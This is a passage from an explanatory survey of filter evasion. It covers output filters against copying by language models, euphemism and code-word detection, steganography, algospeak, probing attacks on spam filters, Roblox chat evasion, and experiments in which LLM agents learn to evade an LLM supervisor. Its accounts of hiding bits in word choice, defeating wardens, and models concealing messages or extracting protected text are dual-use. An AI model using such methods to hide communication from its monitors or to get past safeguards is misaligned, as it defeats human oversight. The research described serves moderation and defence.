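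They didn't test a filter, but their figures show what a simple one would achieve. If it rejected exact copies of the whole passage and had the model try again, the chance that the accepted text was a near-copy would be at least

(71.6 − 14.3) / (100 − 14.3) = 67%.

The filter would do its job perfectly and barely reduce the copying. MemFree is much stricter because it checks every ten-token run.

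Cooper and colleagues found 1,289 passages of *Gatsby* that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 could not reproduce exactly under their settings but had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of nearly reproducing. Often the difference was as small as a space after a dash. Larger Llama 2 models put a smaller share of their probability on the novel's exact wording. The OLMo 2 models showed a slight trend the other way on Wikipedia articles, so larger models don't always vary the wording more.

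Two retests of MemFree had mixed results. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on news articles and measured the longest run of characters it copied. MemFree cut this from 542 characters to 73 on one set of articles but only from 314 to 164 on another, and most of the surrounding text stayed the same. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) aimed to remove 75% of the excess copying, meaning the copying beyond that of a model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. MemFree reached this target in one of six pairings of a large model with a "safe" one.

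Both teams proposed better methods. Zhang and colleagues normalise spaces, punctuation and capitals in the finished reply, then use a Bloom filter to find copied passages. A language model rewrites those passages, and the process repeats until no long quotation remains. If rewriting fails, the system declines to answer. On the first set of articles, 10.9% of replies still had a quotation of more than 50 characters after rewriting, but none did when the system could also decline to answer.

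He and colleagues do not use a list. At each token, their method blends the large model's probabilities with those of the safe model and limits how far the blend can drift from the safe model over the whole reply. When the large model starts reproducing a protected book, the safe model gives the next word a low probability. It presumably does the same for close variants of that word, so they become less likely too. The method met the target for all six pairs. In one pair, a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters restrained a model with 70 billion and slowed it by only about 10%. A much weaker model can therefore restrain a stronger one, at least when the operator can adjust the generator's probabilities directly.

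Commercial systems have the problem as well. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained near-verbatim book text from four of them despite their safeguards, in two cases without adversarial prompting. *ParaPO* (2025) calls output filtering a temporary safeguard that leaves the underlying cause in place. Developers can address the cause in training. *Apertus* (2025) describes models whose training skipped selected tokens, so that they never learned an unbroken passage. Even for texts that appeared up to 128 times in training, the models' output was no closer to the original than unrelated books would be.

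Zhang and colleagues propose paraphrasing as a remedy for copying. That suits a publisher's complaint, because US copyright law protects how an author expresses facts, not the facts themselves. It wouldn't help the phone maker, whose secret is a fact that a paraphrase would still reveal. Even for copyright, Zhang and colleagues leave open how to deal with copying that isn't word for word.

### Euphemism detection

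Users of online forums often get around banned-word lists by replacing a forbidden word with an ordinary one, such as "pot" for marijuana. A moderator who bans "pot" will also block posts about cooking and gardening. A widely known euphemism like this is a paraphrase, but if only a small group knows the second meaning, the word works more like a code agreed in advance.

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, looked for such words by the company they keep. For drugs, their program works like this:

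1. It collects forum sentences that contain known drug names and blanks out the names.
2. BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, ranks candidates for each blank. The program keeps a sentence only if a known drug name is among the top five, because a sentence like "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about almost anything.
3. It adds up each word's probability over the remaining blanks and lists the words with the highest totals as suspected euphemisms.

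A second program guesses what each euphemism means. It gathers the sentences that contain the word, discards those that don't seem to be about drugs, and has a classifier choose the drug that best fits each remaining sentence. The most frequent choice is its first guess.

| | Drugs | Weapons | Sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct among the top 10 suspects | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Correct among the top 100 suspects | 36% | 20% | 19% |
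| Meaning right on first guess | 20% | 33% | 32% |
| Meaning right within three guesses | 38% | 67% | 64% |
| First guess by chance | 3% | 11% | 8% |

These results are better than those of every earlier method that Zhu and colleagues tried, but they are far too inaccurate for automatic blocking. If a forum blocked the top 100 suspected drug euphemisms, up to 64 of those words would be blocked by mistake. The true number is probably lower, because several of the words counted as mistakes were real euphemisms missing from the official list the researchers checked against. The output is more useful as a list of leads for a human moderator.

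The figures also leave out how many euphemisms the program missed, which Zhu and colleagues could not measure. They also did not know whether any forum users were trying to avoid moderation. They expected the program to be somewhat resistant to deliberate evasion, because a writer would have to disguise the rest of the sentence too and might confuse readers. This is reasonable for people who swap one word at a time, but a language model can easily reword the whole sentence and keep it clear.

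Later work has improved on these methods, but it is hard to say by how much. *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection* (2024) addresses drug euphemisms that writers make up on the spot and reports a 76-fold improvement over the best previous methods. If the measure has a maximum of 100%, those methods must have scored below 1.4%, so the figure mainly shows how poorly they detected new euphemisms. *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025) found that a small specialised model was better than GPT-3.5 and another general model at working out what euphemisms mean. Both general models are much weaker than those of 2026, so the comparison may no longer hold.

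Zhu and colleagues' programs also need many examples. They searched nearly 1.3 million posts for drug euphemisms, and could detect a word only if it recurred in contexts that revealed its meaning. A chatbot that mentions "the handset we haven't announced" once, to one customer, leaves no such pattern. To stop it, a filter has to identify what the phrase refers to the first time it appears.

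## Coordination, or codes that sender and reader share

Suppose the phone maker also filters its employees' outgoing email, and one employee wants to tell a journalist that the next phone launches on 3 March. Over dinner, the two agree that "the parcel" means the phone. The employee then writes, "The parcel arrives on the third of March". Even a filter with a perfect command of English would take this for a message about a delivery. Reading more skilfully helps a filter against paraphrase but not against coordination, because the agreed meaning of the code word isn't in the email.

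A sender and reader with shared background knowledge can get a message past the filter without agreeing on a code, because a hint is enough. Say the journalist's birthday is 3 March, and she knows the company lets nobody take leave on a launch day. She can then work out the launch date from the message "I can't come to your party after all, for the reason you'd expect". To catch this, the filter would need to know her birthday and the company's leave policy.

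The employee can also split the message into parts that are each harmless alone. One email lists spring events, and item 14 has a date, 3 March, but no title. Another email, a week later, mentions that the phone is item 14. The operator can counter this by having the filter keep old emails and check them together, but this fails if the employee passes on the second part by telephone.

Real cases often mix coordination with encoding. In July 2022, after violent clashes at banks in the Chinese province of Henan, people online called for help for the depositors of "Dutch banks". The Chinese word for the Netherlands, *helan*, resembles "Henan" (Taipei Times, 2022). The substitution encodes the name by sound, but a reader who had missed the news would have thought the posts were about banks in the Netherlands.

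### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons introduced the standard model of coordination in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every message they exchange. If he sees anything that looks like a code, he will put them both in solitary confinement. They therefore need messages that look innocent but carry hidden information.

Hiding a message's existence in this way is called steganography. Encryption hides only the content, so a filter that can't read an encrypted email can still block it for being encrypted.

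Simmons had in mind a practical problem that Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) describe in *On The Limits of Steganography*. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were supposed to report facts such as the number of missiles but not their location, so each country had to make sure that the other's equipment wasn't secretly sending anything else.

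The warden in Simmons's story lets messages through because he hopes to fool the prisoners with a forged one. The English secret police did this in 1586, when they added a postscript to a letter from Mary Queen of Scots asking for the names of the men who were to assassinate Elizabeth I. Simmons's prisoners therefore attach authentication bits to each message to prove who wrote it, and they use some of these bits to carry the secret.

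In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons explains that each bit hidden this way leaves one less bit for authentication. With 20 authentication bits, a forger who guesses has one chance in 2²⁰, or about a million. If the prisoners use 10 of those bits for the secret, the visible message stays the same, but the forger's chance rises to one in 1,024.

Later writers distinguish passive wardens from active ones. A passive warden only reads the messages and raises the alarm if he suspects something. An active warden may also rewrite them, whether or not he suspects anything. The network normalizer that Handley, Paxson and Kreibich proposed is an active warden. A text filter that checks a private copy and forwards the original is a passive one.

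### Hiding bits in the choice of words

Ordinary prose leaves a writer many free choices, and each can carry information. Suppose the employee and the journalist share a list of eight equally natural ways to open an email, another list of eight ways to close one, and so on. Choosing one of eight carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three binary digits have eight possible values. A 60-bit secret, enough for 12 letters at five bits each, therefore takes 60 / 3 = 20 choices.

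The launch date takes only three, because they allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations and a year has 365 days. In most years 3 March is day 62, and

62 = (0 × 64) + (7 × 8) + 6.

If the phrasings on each list are numbered from 0 to 7, the employee uses number 0 from the first list, number 7 from the second and number 6 from the third. The email can be about anything.

The phrasings are rarely all equally natural, and this lowers the capacity. If people use phrasing *i* with probability *pᵢ*, a choice that keeps to these habits carries at most

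*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* bits.

If people use one of the eight phrasings 65% of the time and each of the others 5%, a choice that follows those frequencies carries 1.9 bits, and sending the 60-bit secret takes 32 choices instead of 20. An employee who used all eight equally often would write oddly, and a warden who compared his emails with his colleagues' might notice. Anderson and Petitcolas give the same warning about swapping "can" and "is able to" too often.

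Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, showed that two people who share a secret key can avoid leaving such traces. In outline, their method works like this:

1. Alice converts her secret into a string of bits.
2. She writes a sentence that she might naturally send next.
3. She feeds the sentence, the key and a running count into a function that returns 0 or 1.
4. If the result matches the next bit of the secret, she sends the sentence. If not, she writes another one and tries again.
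5. Bob, who has the same key and keeps the same count, runs the function on each sentence he receives and reads off the bits.

Alice needs two tries per bit on average. Anderson and Petitcolas had already imagined this method as a word processor that would beep whenever a finished sentence gave the wrong bit, about every other sentence. Hopper and colleagues added a proof that the method is safe.

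To anyone without the key, the function's results look like coin tosses unrelated to the wording, so choosing sentences by them favours no style or subject. As long as Alice has plenty of different sentences to choose from, the ones she sends have practically the same statistics as if she had no secret. A warden who could tell the difference could also tell the function from a truly random one. Cryptographers design such functions so that no feasible amount of computation can do that, so a bigger filter wouldn't help.

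The proof assumes that Alice can produce as many independent, natural sentences as she likes. People can't really do this, because anyone who rewrites a sentence has the earlier version in mind. Hopper and colleagues call this sampling step the weakest point of their constructions. In controlled tests, some language models have hidden short messages in ordinary-looking text, though their success varied by model and task.

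Alice and Bob don't need to have met. Anderson and Petitcolas showed that if Bob has published an encryption key, Alice can encrypt her message with it and hide the result. Bob tries to decrypt everything he receives, and only he will find anything. The basic form of this method works only against a passive warden.

### A warden who rewrites

An active warden can destroy a hidden message without detecting it. If he replaces every opening line with "Dear Sir or Madam", the journalist gets the same number whatever the employee chose. If he standardises all 20 choices, the email carries none of the 60 bits. Hopper and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, he could replace each message with a fresh one of the same general kind, and nothing hidden would survive.

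Partial rewriting is much less effective. Suppose the warden changes one choice in ten at random. The employee can make each choice three times, and the journalist can go with the majority. The journalist then misreads a given choice only if the warden changes at least two of its three copies, which happens less than 3% of the time. This repetition lengthens the message from 20 choices to 60. To close the channel completely, the warden has to know every set of equivalent phrasings that the employee might be using.

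Rewriting also does little against a code that lies in the content. If a filter turns "The parcel arrives on the third of March" into "Your package will be there on March 3", the journalist still learns the date. Anderson and Petitcolas suggest hiding a message in the order of the places a story mentions, so that a censor would have to rework the plot to remove it. But rewriting can disrupt a code that depends on an exact word. For example, they tell of a wartime censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

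Rewriting mostly harms innocent text. During the Second World War, postal censors sometimes deleted harmless sentences or whole paragraphs at random, in case they contained a hidden message. A modern filter could rephrase text instead, but it would need to write about as fluently as the generator and hold back each sentence until it was complete. It would also often introduce errors into contracts, quotations and computer code. A company might accept this for routine replies about deliveries, but probably not for its lawyers' letters.

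### How strangers agree on a code

People who share a code on social media have mostly never met, and nobody directs them. In 2012, Instagram stopped showing search results for some hashtags popular among users who promote eating disorders, and added health warnings to others. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) describes a study, led by Stevie Chancellor, of 2.5 million posts promoting eating disorders from 2011 to 2014. Users almost stopped using the banned tags but replaced them with misspellings, such as "thightgap" for "thighgap". The 17 tags that Instagram had acted against had an average of 40 variants each, or about 680 in all, and one had 107.

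Each misspelled hashtag is an encoding, but people also use hashtags to find each other's posts. A new spelling that nobody else uses leads to an empty page, so users had to settle on the same few. It probably helped that the variants stayed close to the original, so people could guess them, and that Instagram's search brought up dozens of similar tags, so people could see which ones others were using.

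Posts under the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts under the originals. According to Georgia Tech's headline, the ban made things worse, but the users who followed the community to its new tags may have been the most committed ones and might have been just as active without a ban.

On TikTok, "algospeak" means words that users adopt to avoid moderation, real or imagined. Some, like "unalive" for "kill", are now widely known. Others begin as puns that a stranger can work out. In January 2025, TikTok users began saying "cute winter boots" when they meant immigration raids, a pun on the ice such boots are made for and ICE, the US Immigration and Customs Enforcement agency. Tubefilter (2025) reported thousands of new videos about ICE's activities, many of them in coded language. User Mag's *TikTok's 'cute winter boots' trend explained* quotes a user who advised viewers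 to memorise their First Amendment rights before going out in their boots, which is enough context for a viewer to soon realise that the phrase is code.

Codes also spread because they attract attention. A woman who posted protest photos under the boots hashtag told San Diego Magazine that they got far more likes and comments than her posts without hashtags. If people copy whatever seems to work, a phrase can catch on without anyone proposing it. Some people will then use it to attract attention as well as to hide.

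### Codes that the operator knows

Anything that helps strangers learn a code also helps the filter's operator learn it. Suppose each person who knows a code has a one-in-a-thousand chance of explaining it in public. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 1% with ten people, 63% with a thousand, and over 99% with five thousand.

Some codes work even when they are widely known. According to Mic's *4chan's new racist code*, a list assigning brand names to ethnic and religious groups appeared on the message board 4chan on 21 September 2016. "Skype", for example, stood for Jews. Eleven days later, The Next Web published the list in *Racists are using these code-words online to avoid censorship* (2016). When Mic asked Twitter whether it knew about the code, a spokesperson replied with a link to a web page that explained it.

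The code was a response to an anti-harassment project at Jigsaw, Google's sister company, and its purpose was not secrecy. BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* describes it as an attempt to get Google to filter out its own name. Banning "Google" and "Skype" would also block a great many innocent messages. Weibo had the same problem with homophones, but the writers of this code chose common words to create it.

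Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, collected tweets containing the code words from 23 September to 18 October 2016. Use peaked around 4 October, two days after The Next Web's article. They connect the peak with the second presidential debate, but the debate took place on 9 October, so press coverage may be a better explanation. When they later checked the accounts that used the code most, they found no new code words, so these users had evidently not been forced to change anything after the code was exposed.

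Magu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell from the other words in a tweet whether "Skype" meant the company or the slur. They used 1,999 tweets that they had labelled by hand:

| | Flagged | Passed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 873 | 175 | 83% |
| Other tweets | 236 | 715 | 25% |

About half of these tweets were hateful, far more than usual. If only one in a hundred tweets mentioning Skype were hateful, a classifier with the same error rates would flag about 30 harmless tweets for every hateful one. No single neighbouring word was a strong sign of hateful use. The best, a political hashtag, had a correlation of only 0.15 with hateful use, where 1 would be a perfect match.

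The classifier ignored word order, and a modern language model that was given the code should do much better. It could easily tell that someone who skypes her mother every day is talking about video calls. The code has to be found first, and *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (Taylor, 2017) describes a way to do that. Taylor's program finds extremist communities, collects their members' posts and learns which ordinary words have a second meaning there. Like Zhu and colleagues' euphemism detector, it needs many examples, so it can't learn a code that two people made up between themselves.

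### How long codes last

Few people have measured how long a code survives. Most available figures are for how long single posts last, and a message can keep circulating long after one post disappears.

On 10 March 2020, the Chinese state-run magazine *People* published an interview in which Ai Fen, the head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, suggested that the authorities had missed a chance to warn the public about the coronavirus. Censors quickly deleted it from the social media platform WeChat. By the next day, dozens of accounts were reposting it in other forms, according to the South China Morning Post's *Censored coronavirus news shows up again as emoji*. People put it into Morse code, braille, hexadecimal, 3,000-year-old oracle bone script and one of Tolkien's elvish languages, and some wrote it backwards. Freedom House's *Coronavirus cover-ups, disinformation,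 netizen pushback* (2020) shows the interview's opening paragraph in a mixture of emoji and Chinese characters.

Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Evade Social Media Censors to Repost Doctor's Banned Virus Essay* reported that some copies lasted only minutes, while others were still up hours later. Nobody had organised the reposting. *Relay activism and the flows of contentious publicness on WeChat* compares this kind of effort to a relay race, in which a crowd keeps a story in circulation by posting new copies as censors remove the old ones.

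Most of these versions were encodings that few people could read. But someone who came across a page of oracle bone script on WeChat that week could guess which article it was, and the South China Morning Post remarked that readers didn't need to know the languages to get the message. That message was that censors had deleted Ai's interview and people were angry. To learn what she had said in its 8,000 characters, readers still had to decode a version or find a plain one. Pages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, store censored Chinese articles, and China has left the site largely accessible. A hint can lead readers to a text like this, but it can't convey the contents to anyone who doesn't already know them.

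Some protest codes have lasted for months. By August 2025, TikTok users were calling protests "music festivals". The Daily Dot suggested they chose the phrase because festivals are a common, politically neutral topic that TikTok was unlikely to suppress. Axios' *Music festival* (2025) explained the code on 14 August. The Nerd Stash described a video about immigration raids in Minnesota that still used the hashtag. The video probably dates from early 2026, since the Commons Library, an online collection of activist resources, lists coverage of the Minneapolis protests from January and February of that year.

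If so, the code survived for at least five months after a national news outlet had explained it. This is weak evidence that it fooled a filter. Axios found no evidence that TikTok was silencing talk of the Washington protests, and if plain words would also have got through, the code didn't evade a filter. TikTok may also have known about the code and left it alone to avoid blocking people discussing actual festivals.

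### Messages spread over pictures, sound and text

The user in the Minnesota video talked about shopping while holding up a book with a handwritten message about TikTok and the raids. A filter that checked only a transcript of her speech would have found nothing. Senders can also do without words. Children in the online game Toontown used furniture to pass on a code.

According to *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), users in Instagram's eating-disorder communities also began to leave out hashtags and other textual clues altogether, after years of inventing new spellings. A filter that looked for variant spellings could not detect these posts.

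Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026) give two examples from video platforms in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*. Some users post pictures of deer and fawns, which romanticise frailty in pro-eating disorder communities. The other example is a video that combines an empty bowl, the word "breakfast" on the screen, a slow song about wanting a perfect body and a hashtag with an innocent everyday meaning. Each part is harmless alone, but together they make the meaning clear to members of the community. Shaveet and colleagues don't estimate how common such videos are or how many get past moderation.

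A filter that examined the picture, sound and text together would deal with the split, but it would still have to learn what the deer mean. Shaveet and colleagues propose a collection of labelled videos that keeps growing, because the references in them change quickly. Academic studies of such material can take more than one or two years to appear, by which time the community may have moved on to other images. People recovering from eating disorders would contribute examples and explain the references, and clinicians would judge whether the videos promote illness.

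## Learning what a filter blocks by trial and error

A writer with no code and no special skill with words can still get past a filter by sending a message, seeing whether it arrives and changing it if it doesn't. Each block the writer sees reveals something about what the filter rejects. A writer who can't see the blocks has to guess, and the history of spam shows that guessing works poorly by comparison.

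In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attempts to get a short spam message past POPFile, an email filter that scores messages by their words. In the first, he added random words, and the filter let through one in 2,500 messages. In the second, he also put a remote image in each message, so he would know it had arrived if the recipient's email program loaded the image. He trained a second filter on this feedback, and after 10,000 messages to one user he had a small set of words that could get spam through, which the first attempt had not produced. He considered the method impractical, and an email program can defeat it by not loading remote images.

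### A filter with five words

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many tries a spammer needs to get past a linear filter, which adds up word weights and compares the total with a threshold. Many spam filters of the time worked this way.

Suppose such a filter knows five words and blocks any message that scores more than 5:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| pills | +5 |
| cheap | +3 |
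| thanks | −2 |
| meeting | −2 |
| invoice | −4 |

A spammer wants to send "cheap pills", which scores 8. He doesn't know the weights or the threshold, but he does know that a harmless message containing "thanks", "meeting" and "invoice" gets through. He adds his own words to that message one at a time, then removes the harmless ones:

| Try | Words in the message | Score (hidden from the spammer) | Result |
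|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thanks, meeting, invoice, cheap | −5 | Passes |
| 2 | thanks, meeting, invoice, cheap, pills | 0 | Passes |
| 3 | meeting, invoice, cheap, pills | 2 | Passes |
| 4 | invoice, cheap, pills | 4 | Passes |
| 5 | cheap, pills | 8 | Blocked |

After five tries he knows that "invoice" is enough to get his message through. Trying every message that five words allow would have taken 2⁵ = 32 tries. The difference grows quickly with the number of words. With 20 words, this method takes about 20 tries, while there are more than a million possible messages.

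The order in which he removes words can matter. If he had removed "invoice" first, the score would have been 4 and the message would have passed. Removing either "thanks" or "meeting" after that would have raised the score to 6 and got the message blocked, so he would have been stuck with two extra words where one would do. Lowd and Meek's procedure therefore also tries replacing any two changes with a single one, which in this case brings back "invoice". They proved that once no such replacement works, the message has at most twice as many changes as it needs, and that the number of tries grows as a fixed power of the number of words rather than doubling with each new word.

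Getting one message past a filter is much easier than understanding the filter. The spammer never learns the filter's weights, and he may not be able to. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the result is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast.

They tested the procedure on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail email messages. When the simulated spammer could use 23,000 English words, he typically had to change 10 words to get a message past the first filter and 23 to get past the second. More than half of the disguises used at most 17% more changes than the minimum, but finding them took a median of 119,000 tries against the first filter and 261,000 against the second. With only 1,000 common words, the medians fell to 10,000 and 25,000 tries, but the disguises grew to 12 and 34 words. Between a sixth and just over a quarter of the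 runs failed at the start because no change to the body of the message altered how the filter classified it.

### Good words in spam

A list of words that the filter associates with legitimate mail will help any spam message, so a spammer can spread the work of finding the list over millions of emails and doesn't need the shortest possible disguise for each one. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well adding these words to spam works against two kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. A naive Bayes filter sets each word's weight by comparing how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. A maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible.

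A spammer with feedback can find good words like this:

1. He takes a harmless message and turns it into spam one word at a time, until the filter blocks it. The message is now barely over the threshold.
2. He adds a word from the dictionary and sends the message again.
3. If it gets through, the word must be a good one, and he adds it to his list. Then he repeats step 2 with another word.

A longer version of the procedure also compares the good words with each other and keeps the strongest. The table shows how many words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through, and how many tries it takes to find them.

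| | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: tries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best list without feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The figures without feedback are for the most successful of several kinds of guess, which was to add words that are much more common in ordinary writing than in spam. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already used so many of them. (Graham-Cumming mentions a test in which 100 random words got spam past another filter, SpamBayes, but critics objected that the test emails lacked most of the header information that filters use.) Common English words helped a little, but a spammer would have needed about 850 to 2,100 of them.

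Even then, the spammer has to choose the right kind of ordinary writing. The table's figure of 112 words for the naive Bayes filter comes from using words from Reuters news articles, but the maximum entropy filter would have required 735 of them. The figure of 149 for the maximum entropy filter comes from using words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and the naive Bayes filter would have required 257 of those. Without feedback, a spammer can't know which list suits the filter he faces.

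The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam than the other filter at the same false positive rate. But it was easier to get past for a spammer who could test messages against it, because it gave some words very large weights and the spammer could find those words. A filter's accuracy on messages that weren't written to evade it is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist someone who can test it.

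Lowd and Meek considered having the filter occasionally give wrong answers to confuse spammers. But a spammer could get round this by sending each test message several times and going with the majority result, and the wrong answers would cause more mistakes on everyone else's mail. The only defence they found effective was to retrain the filter often. When spam was padded with up to 100 words from the quicker list, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less of it and the maximum entropy filter blocked 99.8% less. After retraining on padded messages, both filters blocked about as much spam, padded or not, as before the attack.

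This shows that an old list soon stops working, but the spammer can look for a new one. Each list takes three or four thousand tries, so the outcome depends on whether he can find new lists faster than the operator can collect examples and retrain. Retraining also gives spammers a way to influence the filter. Graham-Cumming sent 341,700 one-word spam messages to a filter that learned from its own verdicts, and the share of ordinary spam it caught fell from 99.8% to just under 97%. That is a lot of work for a small gain, and he notes that the operator could prevent it by deleting rare words from the filter's records.

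### Retries in Roblox chat

People also learn from blocked messages without using an algorithm. Roblox is a gaming platform with nearly 144 million daily users, many of them children. Its chat filter replaces forbidden text with # signs before the message appears, so players see at once what it blocked.

Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded the chat window in four popular games during 2024 and 2025 and extracted the text with recognition software. They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked text in 88,273 of these messages, or 4.3%.

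They first looked for harmful messages that had got through. Since they couldn't read two million messages, they divided them into conversations of 50 and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, pick out the unsafe ones. They read samples of these and found grooming, sexual content, bullying, threats and requests for personal information. Often no single message was clearly forbidden, and the harm became clear only over the course of the conversation.

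The model was unreliable at detecting unsafe conversations. In a test on 2,000 conversations that people had labelled, it caught 71% of the unsafe ones, and only 31% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe. The researchers read 440 flagged conversations to remove false alarms and found that 322 (73%) were unsafe. This share may be higher because they checked only conversations that the model had marked as "absolutely" unsafe. Reading flagged conversations couldn't recover the unsafe ones that the model missed, so the study gives no exact count of what got past Roblox's filter.

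To study evasion, Kaushik and Hasan followed 94 users whom the filter had already blocked several times. They read 12,612 messages, an average of 134 per user, and stopped when further users showed no new techniques. They found six kinds of retry. The examples below are invented and assume that the filter bans "Falcon".

| Kind of retry | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-line fragmentation | Spreads a word or sentence over several messages | "Fal", then "con" |
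| Lexical retry | Puts the same content in another form or order | "Its name is Falcon", then "Falcon is its name" |
| Altered spelling | Changes, adds or drops letters | "Falkun" |
| Leet speak | Replaces letters with digits or symbols | "F@lc0n" |
| Code word | Uses an abbreviation or substitute that the context explains | "the F" |
| Probing | Tries one variant after another to see what passes | "FLC", then "Falc", then "the bird" |

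Most of these encodings are familiar, but their timing is new, because users changed their wording right after a block and kept the parts that had passed. When the filter kept masking the name of a chat app in one user's messages, the user tried an abbreviation, complained about the masking, and then described how the name begins and ends.

Splitting was the most frequent kind. It works because the filter seems to check each message largely on its own, while other players read the messages in order. Roblox's filter receives every piece, though, and would only have to combine them. Kaushik and Hasan recommend this, but doubt that Roblox could monitor every conversation continuously, since it handles billions of messages a day. Because a few users sent most of the masked messages, they suggest using a slower and better model only for users whose messages have already been blocked many times.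 Simple pattern matching could handle most of the odd spellings.

The study can't show how common evasion is. Kaushik and Hasan chose users with at least seven masked messages because they expected those users to be the most likely to evade the filter, which excluded anyone who gave up after one block. They don't report what share of retries succeeded. The recordings contain only what the filter let through, so the researchers had to infer the masked words from context. Some altered spellings may also be ordinary mistakes by children still learning to write.

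Roblox may have improved its filter since then. Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reports a detection rate of up to 98% for English messages in which users try to give out personal details. That protects less the more attempts a user gets. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a user would have about a 6% chance of getting at least one message through in three attempts, and about a 50% chance in 35.

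### Language models that revise after each block

Language models can go through the same cycle of block and retry much faster. In *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two model-driven agents exchanged information while a third model supervised them. The agents evaded the supervisor because the researchers had instructed them to, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would do this unasked.

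In the first scenario, a password game, each agent had to convey a four-digit password, and the supervisor prohibited anything related to numbers. In the second, a pet trade, a buyer had to convey which animal he wanted and what currency he would pay in, and a seller had to convey a time and a place. The supervisor prohibited any discussion of buying or selling pets.

Each round was a conversation of up to five turns. After every turn, the supervisor checked the text for keywords and then had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge its meaning. If the supervisor found a violation, it ended the round with a score of zero and gave its reasons. The agents recorded these violations and used them to revise their strategies before the next round. They kept one set of strategies for avoiding blocks and another for being understood. If a conversation reached the fifth turn, each agent had to state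 what it had learned from the other.

Cai and colleagues ran 15 trials of 50 rounds for each condition. Over the rounds, the conversations generally grew longer and the agents conveyed more of the information correctly. In the password game, though, most models peaked around round 20, got worse and then recovered. Accuracy stayed low in that game because everyday language offers few indirect ways to express four arbitrary digits. It was higher in the pet trade, where an agent could describe an animal without naming it.

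| Model behind the agents | Total turns, password game | Total turns, pet trade |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 84.2 | 136.2 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 59.7 | 65.2 |
| Qwen-turbo | 50.8 | 50.5 |

If these totals cover a whole trial, the maximum is 50 × 5 = 250 turns. On that reading, even gpt-4o averaged only 2.7 turns per round in the pet trade and 1.7 in the password game, so the supervisor was still stopping many conversations early.

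The capability gap seems to have mattered more in the pet trade than in the password game. Agents using gpt-4o, a larger model than the supervisor, lasted almost twice as long in the pet trade as agents using the supervisor's own model, but only 12% longer in the password game. A better generator gains little if there are few ways to express the subject. The ranking also depended on the measure, because DeepSeek V2 overtook gpt-4o in accuracy during the last rounds of the pet trade.

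*Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the experiment with the older GPT-3.5 as the supervisor, supports the same conclusion. In its pet trade scenario, agents using GPT-4 did about as well by round 10 as agents using GPT-3.5 did by round 25, so the stronger model needed fewer blocks to learn from. All these models, agents and supervisors alike, are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date.

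To test whether people could follow the disguised conversations, Cai and colleagues had 40 volunteers each rate ten successful dialogues by gpt-4o agents. Average ratings were at least 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 for most measures, including how clear the hidden meaning was and how well the dialogue would avoid detection. The volunteers were not professional moderators, and they knew before rating the dialogues that they came from a moderated setting, so they had reason to look for a hidden meaning. They also rated their own understanding, which is weaker evidence than having them write down the animal or password. The researchers themselves thought many of the dialogues sounded forced.

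Finally, the researchers tested how much the method of revising strategies contributed. Their agents used a genetic algorithm, which keeps strategies that have worked, combines some of them and adds new ones based on recent blocks. In a simpler version, a model rewrote the whole set of strategies each time. This was sometimes slightly ahead in the first 35 rounds, but the genetic algorithm did better overall, and its lead grew after round 35. Rewriting the whole set presumably also discards strategies that work.

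Both versions received the supervisor's explanations, so this comparison doesn't show how much the feedback helped. Measuring that would have required agents that were never told why, or even whether, the supervisor had stopped them. Real filters rarely explain a block in such detail, so learning is probably slower outside the simulation. The researchers also did no statistical tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

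### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Even a very good filter fails against someone with enough free tries. Suppose one try in 1,000 succeeds and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds is

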